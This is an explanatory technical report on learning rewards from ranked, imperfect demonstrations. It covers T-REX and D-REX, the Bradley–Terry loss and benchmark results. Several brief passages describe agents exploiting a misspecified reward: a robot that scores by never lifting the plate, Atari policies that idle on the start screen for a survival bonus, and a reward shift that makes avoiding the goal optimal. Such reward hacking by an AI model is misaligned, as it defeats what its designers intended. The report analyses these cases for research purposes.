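# Learning reward functions from ranked demonstrations without labels, and the need for online rollouts

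## What problem do ranked demonstrations solve?

Learning from ranked demonstrations is a family of machine-learning methods that infer the goal of a task from attempts of differing quality. The learner, typically a program that controls a robot or plays a video game, receives recordings of several attempts, ranked from worst to best. It works out a scoring rule that agrees with the ranking, then practises until it scores well under that rule. The methods belong to imitation learning, in which a system learns a skill from examples instead of hand-written instructions. Systems trained with standard imitation learning techniques tend to perform poorly when their examples are poor. Methods that use ranked demonstrations are meant to address this weakness, so they don't require any of the attempts to be good.

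Even skilled people can give poor demonstrations. In *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026), skilled operators used virtual-reality controllers to steer a two-armed robot as it carried a plate of eight small tomatoes from a table to a raised surface. The tomatoes roll if the plate tilts too much or moves abruptly. On this task and two others, standing a marker pen upright and pouring wine, the operators succeeded in at most one attempt out of ten. Yet most imitation methods assume that the people giving demonstrations are near-optimal, or at least all equally skilled, according to *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

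Suppose a clumsy operator has recorded ten attempts with the tomato plate. The plate tips over immediately in the worst attempt, and five of the eight tomatoes arrive in the best. No recording shows the task done properly, but anyone who watched all ten could roughly rank them from worst to best.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process. Its *state* is the situation at one moment, including the positions of the robot's arms, the tilt of the plate, and the position of each tomato. An *action* is a command the robot carries out in that state, such as raising the left gripper by a few millimetres. A *policy* is the rule for choosing actions. It may specify a single action for each state, or assign a probability π(a | s) to every action a available in state s. A *reward function* r assigns each state, or each state-action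 pair, a number for how good it is.

A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of states, with or without the actions taken, and a *demonstration* is a trajectory that someone supplies as an example of an attempt at the task. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory τ gives its *return*:

J(τ) = r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and with γ = 1 all future rewards count equally. According to *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), practitioners mostly choose a value close to 1. If the robot's only reward is one point for each tomato that reaches the raised surface, then with γ = 1 the operator's best attempt has a return of 5 and a perfect attempt has a return of 8.

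*Reinforcement learning* uses trial and error to search for a policy with a high expected return. The robot takes an action, receives a reward, adjusts its policy and tries again. A *rollout* is one run of a policy, which produces one new trajectory. A tomato may fall at the end of the journey because of a jerk several seconds earlier, so the algorithm has to identify which action caused the fall. It also has to try unfamiliar movements to find better ones, and the robot will drop the plate in some of these attempts. *Online* methods run policies in the real or simulated environment while learning, whereas *offline* methods use only a fixed dataset.

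All of this requires a reward function, and writing one by hand is difficult. Gammelli and colleagues warn that an optimiser can exploit a reward in ways its designer never wanted. For example, if a robot earns one point for every second that all eight tomatoes sit on the plate, it can collect points indefinitely by never lifting the plate. Demonstrations seem to avoid this problem, since the operator only has to show the task. The task's real reward, the *ground-truth reward*, stays hidden from the learner, and researchers use it afterwards to score the result. This is one reason so many of the experiments use video games and simulators, where researchers can look up the real reward.

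### Why imitation tends to stop at the demonstrator's level

The simplest way to use demonstrations is *behavioural cloning*, which adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible in the states where they were taken. Formally, it maximises the product of π(a | s) over all recorded state-action pairs. This objective includes no reward, so if the operator always jerks the plate at lift-off, the policy is trained to reproduce the jerk.

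A cloned policy therefore usually performs about as well as the demonstrator on average, according to Brown, Goo and Niekum's *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019). The paper allows for a small gain when the demonstrator's mistakes are roughly uniformly random, because the intended action is then still the most common one, but cloning does not correct habitual mistakes in this way. Cloning can also do worse than the demonstrator, because a small error takes the robot into a state that no recording covers, where it is likely to make a larger one. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026), a study of robot hands, describes another cause. Operators respond to cues on their own display that the policy never receives, so movements that were consistent for the operator can look inconsistent in the training data.

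*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) infers a reward function from the demonstrations and then trains a policy on that reward. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, 2000) defines the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. In principle, the reward should carry over to situations that the demonstrator never met. But assuming that the behaviour is optimal causes problems when the demonstrator makes mistakes. Ordinary IRL looks for a reward under which the demonstrator's behaviour is near-optimal, so if the operator drops three tomatoes every time, the fitted reward has to rate dropping three tomatoes as a good result, and a policy that optimises this reward will drop them too.

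Abbeel and Ng proved in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) that their algorithm produces a policy that performs close to the expert on the expert's own unknown reward, even if the algorithm never recovers that reward. This guarantee is not much help when the expert is clumsy. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) that inverse reinforcement learning methods that fit rewards by maximum likelihood tend to give high reward to whatever the demonstrator did often. For example, if an operator hesitates at the edge of the table in every recording, the robot may learn that hovering there is part of the task.

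In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) trained a cloning method on demonstrations from partly trained programs playing eight Atari games. It scored below the average demonstration in all eight, with 13 points against 14.5 in Breakout and 0 against 373.3 in Seaquest. The method saw only the screen and had to guess the demonstrator's actions, which probably accounts for part of the shortfall. In the later automatic-ranking study, Brown and colleagues cloned recorded actions directly on seven Atari games and two simulated robots, and the clones mostly scored closer to the demonstrator's average.

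Cloning and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) did each beat the best demonstration in one of those nine tasks. Cloning scored 1,014 against the demonstration's 850 in the game Q\*bert, but its scores varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of 721) that the margin means little. GAIL, which trains a policy until a second network can no longer distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrator's, scored 2,700 against 1,168 on a simulated hopping robot. Both techniques therefore usually do no better than the best demonstration, and neither offers a dependable way to exceed it.

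One way to improve a model trained on demonstrations is to add a reward. In *π∗0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the robotics company Physical Intelligence started with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. They ran it on real robots, labelled each trial by its outcome, and trained it further on the results and human corrections. Throughput more than doubled on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso. But this method requires someone to supply the outcomes and corrections, and robots that can fail safely.

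### The reward that fits everything

Another problem with ordinary IRL, even when the demonstrator is perfect, is that many different reward functions make the same behaviour optimal. The extreme case is the reward function that gives every state zero. Every trajectory then has a return of zero, so every policy is optimal, including the operator's. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, a 2018 introduction to the field, notes that this function is always a possible solution to the IRL problem. It fits the ten tomato recordings perfectly, but it would fit recordings of any other behaviour equally well.

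IRL methods deal with this by adding a rule to choose among the candidates. Ng and Russell favoured the reward that most sharply separates the demonstrator's policy from the alternatives, with a penalty on large rewards. A later approach, maximum causal entropy, picks the least specific reward that is still consistent with the demonstrations. Both rules exclude the degenerate zero reward, but they keep the demonstrator as the standard. *Multi-task Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that the reward recovered by maximum causal entropy still matches the expert's performance.

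A ranking removes the zero with evidence. Say that attempt 3 lost every tomato and attempt 7 delivered four. If attempt 7 ranks strictly higher, the learned reward function r̂ has to satisfy

Σ r̂(s) over attempt 3 < Σ r̂(s) over attempt 7.

An all-zero reward can't satisfy the requirement that the worse demonstration have a lower total reward than the better one, because 0 < 0 is false. Brown and colleagues point out that a single pair of unequally ranked demonstrations is therefore enough to rule it out. A reward that gives every state the same non-zero number also fails if the two demonstrations are equally long. If the better demonstration is longer, a constant positive reward meets the requirement, and the robot learns only to keep going.

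More importantly, a reward learned from a ranking has to explain why attempt 7 was better than attempt 3, rather than why the operator behaved as they did, as in ordinary IRL. Attempt 7 doesn't have to be good for this to work, and neither does the best of the ten. If the better recordings differ from the worse ones in having a level plate with more tomatoes on it, a reward built on those features will score eight delivered tomatoes above five, although nobody ever delivered eight. Correctly scoring behaviour that is better than any demonstration is called *extrapolation*. A ranking makes extrapolation possible but doesn't guarantee it, since another reward could agree with the whole order and still be wrong about deliveries of more than five tomatoes. The report later covers some formal results on how much ambiguity a ranking removes.

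Judging an attempt at a task is often easier than performing the task. Song and colleagues found that operators who could hardly ever complete a task could immediately say what had gone wrong, which is the kind of knowledge needed to rank attempts. Sometimes there is no ranking to give, as in the case Kim and colleagues raise of demonstrators who are equally good overall but specialise in different tasks. Their alternative replaces the ranking with a stated limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of optimal, but this requires knowing that limit.

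Preference-based IRL was already fitting rewards to comparisons in the early 2010s, before the methods that made the approach prominent. Its reward functions were linear in hand-made features. A designer would list quantities such as tilt, speed and tomatoes remaining, and the algorithm would find a weight for each. T-REX, the 2019 method that the next section explains, used a neural network to learn the features instead.

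### What "without labels" can mean

Papers in this area often advertise learning without labels, and they mean at least three different things by it.

In the weakest sense, "without labels" means that no step in a demonstration comes with a reward. For example, nobody tells the robot that tilting the plate at the fourth second lost it two points. Every method for learning a reward from ranked demonstrations is label-free in this sense, because its purpose is to infer the per-step rewards.

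In a stronger sense, "without labels" means that whole trajectories have no numerical scores either. The ranking shows that attempt 7 beat attempt 3, but not by how much. Some earlier IRL methods used scored trajectories. Here the learner doesn't need scores, even when the researchers have them. In most of their experiments, Brown and colleagues sorted the demonstrations by ground-truth return and gave the learner only the order.

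In the strongest sense, "without labels" means that no person has supplied preference labels, which are judgements that one trajectory is better than another. The ranking then has to come from how the trajectories were produced. D-REX, the method in the automatic-ranking study, ranks them by adding more and more random noise to a cloned policy and assuming that noisier runs are worse.

A method may also need no "action labels", which means only that the recordings can leave out the actions, as a video does.

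Pan and colleagues estimate each demonstrator's skill from unlabelled data, using the fact that better demonstrators produce a larger share of good actions. Their algorithm can separate two kinds of behaviour this way, but the data don't show which kind is good, so it needs at least one answer from an expert.

### From ranking to policy

Methods that learn from ranked demonstrations go through the same three stages, however they differ in detail:

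1. Obtain a ranking. A person sorts the ten tomato recordings, or some automatic procedure generates trajectories whose order follows from how it made them.
2. Fit a reward. An algorithm adjusts a reward function until better-ranked trajectories receive higher predicted returns.
3. Optimise a policy. Reinforcement learning runs as usual, with the learned reward in place of the real one.

The middle stage, fitting the reward to the ranking, is a classification problem over pairs of recordings and can run on a computer without moving the robot. In the usual version of the third stage, the robot has to move to practise, and it will drop tomatoes as it does. Whether it also has to move in the first stage depends on where the ranking comes from. A person can rank existing recordings, but D-REX has to run its noisy policies to produce the recordings it ranks.

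## How does a ranking become a reward function?

After someone ranks the ten tomato recordings, an algorithm has to turn that ranking into a rule for scoring single moments. T-REX (Trajectory-ranked Reward EXtrapolation) trains a neural network to do this. The network takes in one state and outputs one number, the predicted reward r̂(s). For the tomato robot, the input could be a description of the arms, the plate and the tomatoes at one instant. In the Atari experiments of Brown and colleagues, it was four consecutive frames. The network doesn't need action labels.

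To score a whole attempt τ, T-REX runs the network on every state and adds up the outputs:

Ĵ(τ) = Σ r̂(s), over all states s in τ

The network's weights are random at first, so these totals are arbitrary, and attempt 3 may well get a higher total than attempt 7. Training adjusts the weights until the totals match the ranking as closely as possible.

### The Bradley–Terry model

Gradient descent trains a neural network through many small weight changes that each reduce some measure of error. The number of wrongly ordered pairs would be a poor measure, because a small weight change usually leaves it the same. T-REX therefore uses a smoother measure based on the Bradley–Terry model.

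Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented their model in 1952 for paired comparisons, such as matches between players or tastings of two wines. Each competitor i has a positive strength pᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). For example, a player of strength 3 beats a player of strength 1 three times out of four. The Elo ratings in chess use the same model on a different scale.

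Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, applied this model to behaviour. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and treated the exponential of a clip's total predicted reward as its strength. Their system kept asking for new comparisons while the policy trained. T-REX uses the same expression, but all of its comparisons come from a ranking supplied at the start. If τⱼ ranks above τᵢ, the predicted probability of that result is

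P = exp Ĵ(τⱼ) / [exp Ĵ(τᵢ) + exp Ĵ(τⱼ)]

and the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

L = −Σ log P, over all pairs in which τⱼ ranks above τᵢ.

This is the cross-entropy loss that programmers use for any classifier with two classes. The classes here are "the first trajectory is better" and "the second trajectory is better". P depends only on the gap between the two totals, as a few examples show:

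| Predicted return of the worse attempt | Predicted return of the better attempt | P | Loss | 1 − P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.95 |

The last column gives the slope of the loss, which determines how strongly a pair affects the weights. A pair that the network puts in the wrong order by three points has about twenty times the effect of a pair it puts in the right order by three points. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that the network still gets wrong or can barely separate. The same loss has since become the standard way to train reward models for language models, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025).

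T-REX learns a score for each state from rankings of whole attempts. A simplified reward function with two adjustable numbers shows how. One number scores each step when the plate is level, and the other scores each step when it is tilted. Attempts 7 and 3 each last 50 steps, and the plate is level for 40 steps of attempt 7 but only 15 steps of attempt 3. Both numbers start at zero, so both attempts total zero and P is 0.5.

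A gradient step changes each condition's score in proportion to 1 − P times how much more often the condition occurs in the better attempt. Attempt 7 has 25 more level steps and 25 fewer tilted ones. With a step size of 0.001, the score for "level" rises to 0.0125 and the score for "tilted" falls to −0.0125. The attempts' totals become 0.375 and −0.25, and P rises to 0.65. The score for a condition that is equally common in both attempts, such as gripping the plate, would not change.

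A neural network replaces the two numbers with many thousands of weights and uses the same weights to score every state. Raising the score of one level plate therefore also raises the score of similar plates in states that nobody recorded. Any extrapolation beyond the demonstrations comes from sharing weights in this way, and so do some mistakes. If the sun was out during the better attempts, a reward function that works from camera images may reward sunlight instead of good performance.

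### What the loss leaves open

The all-zero reward function no longer fits the ranking, but many others fit it equally well. The simplest ambiguity comes from adding a constant to every state's reward. Suppose two 50-step attempts have predicted returns of 2 and 3. Adding 0.1 to every state's reward raises the returns to 7 and 8, so the gap is still 1 and P is still 0.73. The constant changes P only if the attempts differ in length. If the better attempt had lasted 80 steps with the same original return of 3, the new returns would be 7 and 11, and P would rise to 0.98.

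danieltakeshi (2021), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Preferences*, notes that trajectories of unequal length are usable if one normalises by length. But dividing each total by the number of steps makes the constant cancel in every pair, so the ranking then contains no information about it at all.

Adding a constant to every step's reward can change what a policy learns to do. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that loses one point for every step it takes to reach a goal, so its best policy is to get there quickly. If 2 is added to every step's reward, each step earns a point, and the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Comparisons between equally long segments can't distinguish these two reward functions. The problem disappears if every episode lasts the same number of steps, because the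 constant then adds the same amount to every policy's return. Knox and colleagues suggest this may be partly why researchers so often force tasks to have a fixed length.

The ranking also leaves the scale of the reward undetermined. Suppose a reward function already orders every pair correctly, with a gap of 1 between the two rewards in each pair. Doubling its outputs makes the gaps 2 and cuts the loss per pair from 0.31 to 0.13. Multiplying the original outputs by ten cuts it to about 0.00005. The loss keeps falling as the outputs grow and never reaches a minimum. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (2017) describes this as a general property of cross-entropy whenever a classifier can get every example right.

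The same effect occurs in tournaments, where the estimated strength of a player who has won at least once and never lost goes to infinity, as *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) points out. The top demonstration in a strict ranking is always such a player, because it beats all the others.

Repeated, inconsistent judgements would determine the scale. If 73% of a large crowd preferred attempt 7 to attempt 3, and the crowd's mistakes followed the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap between the two rewards would have to be 1. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that noisy comparisons of this kind reveal more about the reward than error-free ones, which show only the order. The result assumes unlimited data and mistakes that follow the formula exactly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based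 Reward Modeling* (2024) likewise proves that, given enough annotated comparisons, the estimated reward converges to the true one up to an added constant.

A T-REX ranking records which demonstration in each pair is better. When researchers rank the demonstrations by their true returns, every comparison is correct, and nothing in the data corresponds to a probability such as 0.73. The loss then uses a probability to fit the network, not to describe how the researchers made the ranking.

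A good fit to the rankings doesn't guarantee a good reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* constructs a one-step task and a finite dataset for which every reward that maximises the T-REX likelihood is wrong about the best action. The counterexample also applies to D-REX, because D-REX fits its reward with the same loss. It is designed solely to make the method fail, so it is little evidence of how often this happens in practice.

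### Training on snippets

Twelve demonstrations yield only 66 pairs, which is very little data for training a network that takes game screens as input. T-REX gets more pairs by comparing short snippets of the demonstrations. It picks two demonstrations at random, takes a snippet of the same length from each, and labels the snippet from the higher-ranked demonstration as the better one. Nine demonstrations of 1,000 steps each make only 36 pairs, but they contain more than 32 million pairs of 50-step snippets. Brown and colleagues drew 5,000 random pairs of 50-step snippets for the simulated robots, and 6,000 pairs of snippets between 50 and 100 observations long for most of the Atari games.

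Many of these labels are wrong. The operator may hold the plate level for the first few seconds of attempt 3, and attempt 7 includes the moments when four tomatoes roll off. Pairing those two stretches would train the network to give a higher reward for losing tomatoes than for keeping them. The method relies on such pairs being in the minority. Unless the network memorises them, they probably also limit the scale of the reward, because large outputs produce a high loss when the label contradicts them, such as the 3.05 in the table.

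To account for mistaken labels, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. This keeps P from falling below 0.05, so a single bad label adds at most about 3.0 to the loss, whereas the T-REX loss has no such limit.

In the Atari games, when a snippet starts also matters. Late in a game, the screen may show a harder level or fewer remaining targets, so a late snippet from a poor game can look more advanced than an early snippet from a good one. T-REX therefore samples the worse game's snippet first, then takes the better game's snippet from the same time or later. Brown and colleagues found that this worked better than choosing both at random. They suggest this is likely because the rule excludes the misleading comparisons and encourages a reward that rises as the game progresses.

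The Breakout results fit the second reason. In Breakout, the player knocks out bricks with a ball and scores points each time one breaks. Of the screens the researchers checked, the learned reward was highest for one with many bricks gone and lowest for one with none gone. The learned reward had become a measure of progress, which differs from the game's own reward but leads to much the same play.

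Short snippets failed in the racing game Enduro, where a reward trained on them produced a policy that scored no points. Brown and colleagues instead compared whole games of Enduro, keeping only every third to sixth frame. *SPLASH!* (2025), which develops a related method for long tasks, suggests that T-REX does badly on some long games partly because their sections are hard to compare with each other.

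### From a fitted network to a usable reward

Brown and colleagues stress that none of the steps so far need interaction with the environment, and later work has made use of this. *TROFI* (2025) trains a reward with the T-REX loss on a ranked subset of a fixed dataset, then uses that reward to label every state in the full dataset. *A Context Engineering Framework for Improving Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) applies the T-REX loss to recorded runs of business software agents and also learns its policy offline.

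The original method then runs ordinary reinforcement learning in the environment, where the reward's undetermined scale becomes a practical problem. In theory, multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which policy is best, but *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) warns that deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to reward scale. The paper's system, whose network design T-REX adapted for its Atari experiments, regularly rescales its rewards to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05.

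For the simulated robots, Brown and colleagues trained an *ensemble* of five networks, each on different random snippet pairs. A single network can learn a chance pattern in its training data, but five networks trained separately are less likely to share the same error. The scale of each network's outputs is arbitrary, so the researchers divided each network's outputs by their standard deviation before averaging them. Otherwise, the network with the largest outputs would dominate the average.

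For Atari, they passed the predicted reward through a sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. This keeps the rewards small, but it also makes them all positive, so each extra frame of play adds to the total and the policy is rewarded for staying alive. That incentive suits most Atari games, but it comes from the sigmoid, not from the ranking.

A sigmoid can also reverse an order that the network has learned. For example, two states with predicted rewards of 4 and 0 have a higher total than two states with 1.5 each, 4 against 3. After the sigmoid, the totals are about 1.48 and 1.64, so the second pair ranks higher.

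### Results on simulated robots

Brown and colleagues first tested T-REX on three robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo: the two-legged HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper, and the four-legged Ant. Each has to move forward as fast as possible without falling. To produce demonstrations, the researchers trained an agent on the true reward with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Over 500 training steps, they saved a copy of the policy, called a *checkpoint*, every five steps and recorded one 1,000-step run from each checkpoint. They then kept only the worst runs, sorted them by true return, and gave T-REX the order. They varied how many runs they kept to test T-REX on demonstrations of different quality.

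The scores below are distances travelled. BCO is the cloning method that must infer the demonstrator's actions, and GAIL is generative adversarial imitation learning.

| Robot and number of demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 23.6 | 8.4 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 57.1 | 26.3 |
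| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| Hopper, worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 4.4 | 11.0 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 4.6 | 12.6 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 26.6 | 5.8 |

T-REX went further than the best demonstration in seven of the eight settings. The clearest case is HalfCheetah with nine demonstrations, which all showed a slow crawl. The new policy crawled in a similar style but went almost four times as far as the best of them, though still far short of the 199 that a PPO agent reached with the true reward. On Hopper, T-REX came close to the limit of 15.9. It did badly on Ant throughout. With 40 demonstrations, it covered less than a seventh of the best demonstrator's distance, and with 12 it beat the best demonstration but covered only 4.9 when 182 was possible.

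Brown and colleagues added a hand-written control penalty to the rewards learned from the ranking. The penalty, taken from the simulator's standard reward function, subtracts points for large forces at the joints. They found that a policy trained on the penalty alone didn't learn to move forward, so the learned part was necessary. But the penalty gave T-REX a piece of the true reward that it didn't have to learn from the ranking. The penalty's influence also depended on the scale of the learned reward, which the researchers set by normalisation because the ranking doesn't determine it. Christiano and colleagues had removed the same kind of penalty from their robot tasks, reasoning that a person watching a video can't see joint forces.

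### Results on Atari games

The Atari experiments used no control penalty, and their input was raw images, which are harder to learn from. For each of eight games, Brown and colleagues recorded 12 full playthroughs from checkpoints of a PPO agent and again sorted them by true score. They blacked out the score and the number of lives on the screen, because a network could otherwise use the displayed score instead of learning about the gameplay. In some games they hid other indicators too, such as the oxygen meter in the submarine game Seaquest. They then trained the policy on the learned reward for 50 million frames.

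| Game | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 686 | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 14.5 | 32 | 221 |
| Enduro | 39.8 | 84 | 587 |
| Hero | 6,742 | 13,235 | 0 |
| Pong | −15.6 | −6 | −2 |
| Q\*bert | 627 | 800 | 32,346 |
| Seaquest | 373 | 600 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 333 | 600 | 1,033 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration, BCO and GAIL in seven of the eight games, and more than doubled the best demonstration's score in four. In Breakout it scored nearly seven times as much as the best demonstration, but in Pong it only reduced a six-point defeat to a two-point defeat, and in Hero it scored zero.

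The figures are somewhat inflated because Brown and colleagues trained three policies per game and reported the best one's average score over 30 plays. Picking the best policy requires the true score, so someone with only the ranking would have to choose another way, perhaps by watching the policies play.

Brown and colleagues also compared their scores with those in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. That system started from four to seven demonstrations per game, on average 38 times better than those given to T-REX, and received about 3,400 preference labels during training. T-REX scored higher in three of the seven games both played, Breakout, Q\*bert and Seaquest, using a ranking that a person could produce with at most 66 comparisons. The other system scored higher in the remaining four, including Hero, where it scored 35,000 points and T-REX scored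 0. The comparison is loose because the two systems had such different data, but it suggests that a small ranked set of poor demonstrations can sometimes be more useful than a few good demonstrations and thousands of labels.

### Who supplied the demonstrations and the order

In these main experiments, the demonstrations came from a program that was learning from the true reward, and they were ranked by their true returns, so no person played or ranked anything. Brown and colleagues separately tested rankings based on crowd workers' judgements, deliberately scrambled rankings, and rankings based on when the agent had produced each demonstration.

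Both choices probably made the task easier. A ranking by true return can separate two games that differ by a few points, which a human viewer might well call equal. Checkpoints from a learning agent tend to range from near-random play to modest competence, so the better runs differ from the worse ones in ways that affect the score. Ten attempts by one operator carrying tomatoes would be closer in quality, and much of the difference between them might be luck.

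Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX on recordings of novice human players. For each of five games, they selected 12 recordings with different scores from the public Atari Grand Challenge dataset. They kept T-REX's settings the same as in the earlier tests.

| Game | Average novice | Best novice | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 1,275 | 2,600 | 0 |
| Ms Pacman | 818 | 1,360 | 551 |
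| Q\*bert | 440 | 875 | 6,869 |
| Space Invaders | 290 | 470 | 1,092 |
| Video Pinball | 2,864 | 4,210 | 20,000 |

T-REX beat the best novice in three games and did worse than the average novice in the other two, which both involve navigating a maze. The gains in the first three show that T-REX doesn't need its demonstrations to come from a learning program. But the demonstrations were still ranked by the games' own scores, so the test didn't show whether the players could have ranked them well enough themselves.

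## How can demonstrations be ranked without anyone labelling them?

The novices' recordings came with game scores, but most recordings of a clumsy operator carrying tomatoes would not. The simplest automatic method is to rank later attempts above earlier ones. If the operator recorded all ten attempts in one afternoon, the later ones are probably better because the operator had more practice.

### Ranking by time

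Brown and colleagues tried this with T-REX on the simulated robots, using the same demonstrations from checkpoints of a PPO agent in training. They ranked the demonstrations by when the agent produced them instead of by true return. The scores are again distances travelled.

| Robot and number of demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX, true order | T-REX, time order |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 |
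| HalfCheetah, worst 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 |
| Hopper, worst 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| Hopper, worst 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 |

With demonstrations ranked by time, T-REX beat the best demonstration in the same seven settings as with the true order. The clearest loss from ranking by time was on Hopper with 18 demonstrations. The distance travelled there fell from 15.8 to 11.2, slightly less than GAIL's, and neither T-REX figure varied much between runs.

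The test did use some scores, because the researchers had picked out the worst runs by their true returns. The demonstrator was also a program optimising the true reward, and such programs tend to improve fairly steadily. Human learners, as Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) point out in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, make mistakes and may not improve from one attempt to the next. An operator might tire after the sixth attempt, or get worse for a while after trying a new grip. If the operator's skill had stopped changing before the recordings began, the time order would contain no information about quality.

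### Ranking by noise

D-REX (Disturbance-based Reward Extrapolation) doesn't need a demonstrator who is still learning. It makes its own worse attempts, starting from a few unranked demonstrations or even just one:

1. Clone the demonstrator's policy, which requires recorded actions.
2. Choose several noise levels ε between 0 and 1. At each step of a run, the robot takes a random action with probability ε and the clone's action otherwise.
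3. Run the noisy clone several times at each level.
4. Rank every run above all runs with more noise, and treat runs at the same level as equal.
5. Fit a reward to this ranking with the T-REX loss.
6. Train a new policy on that reward with reinforcement learning.

With ε = 0, the tomato robot would carry the plate about as well as the operator. With ε = 0.25, a quarter of its commands would be random and it would spill more. With ε = 1, its arms would twitch aimlessly and the plate might never leave the table. Nobody has to watch or compare these runs, but the robot has to perform them.

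As in T-REX, the fitted reward should favour features that are more common in the better runs, such as a level plate, and penalise those more common in the worse runs, such as rolling tomatoes. But jerky arm movements also become more common with noise, so the reward may penalise them as much as it penalises spilled tomatoes.

For the simulated robots, Brown and colleagues used 20 noise levels from 0 to 0.95. For the Atari games, they used 0.02, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. They avoided zero in the games because a clone with no randomness can get stuck. In Breakout, for example, the player has to release a new ball after losing one, and a clone that never learned to do this would wait forever.

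They also added four recordings of a player doing nothing for 500 steps to each game's data, and ranked them below everything else. Without these, the learned reward often gave a small bonus for staying alive, and some policies stayed on the start screen to collect it. The researchers acknowledge that this builds some knowledge of the task into the reward. The Atari version therefore isn't quite free of human judgement, although one rule ("doing nothing is worst") takes far less effort than ranking recordings.

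The training labels record which of two runs had less noise, but not how much less. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020), a later method covered in the next section, also uses the size of the difference by estimating how performance changes with noise.

### When more noise means more mistakes

D-REX's ranking is correct only if noise makes the clone perform worse. Brown and colleagues analyse this in a simplified model where each state has exactly one best action among |A|. The clone picks the best action with probability β, while a randomly chosen action is the best one with probability 1/|A|.

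A step can go wrong in two ways. If the clone's choice is the best action, the step goes wrong only when noise replaces it with one of the others, which has probability ε(1 − 1/|A|). If the clone's choice is wrong, the step stays wrong unless a random draw happens to hit the best action, so the probability of a mistake is 1 − ε/|A|. Weighting these by β and 1 − β gives the overall probability of a wrong action:

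p(ε) = βε(1 − 1/|A|) + (1 − β)(1 − ε/|A|) = (1 − β) + ε(β − 1/|A|)

The first term, 1 − β, is the clone's error rate without noise. The second term grows with ε only if β is greater than 1/|A|, so noise raises the error rate only if the clone picks the best action more often than random guessing would. The table shows the probability of a wrong action when there are four actions.

| Noise ε | Clone right 60% of the time | Clone right 25% of the time | Clone right 10% of the time |
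|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

As noise increases, the clone that is right 60% of the time gets steadily worse, so D-REX would rank its runs correctly. Noise makes no difference to the clone that is right 25% of the time. It improves the clone that is right 10% of the time, so D-REX would rank that clone's runs backwards.

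The paper then assumes that |A| is large and drops 1/|A|, leaving 1 − β(1 − ε). This simpler formula rises with noise for any β above zero, so it no longer shows that the clone must beat guessing. With only four actions, it also gives an error rate of 1.00 at full noise instead of 0.75.

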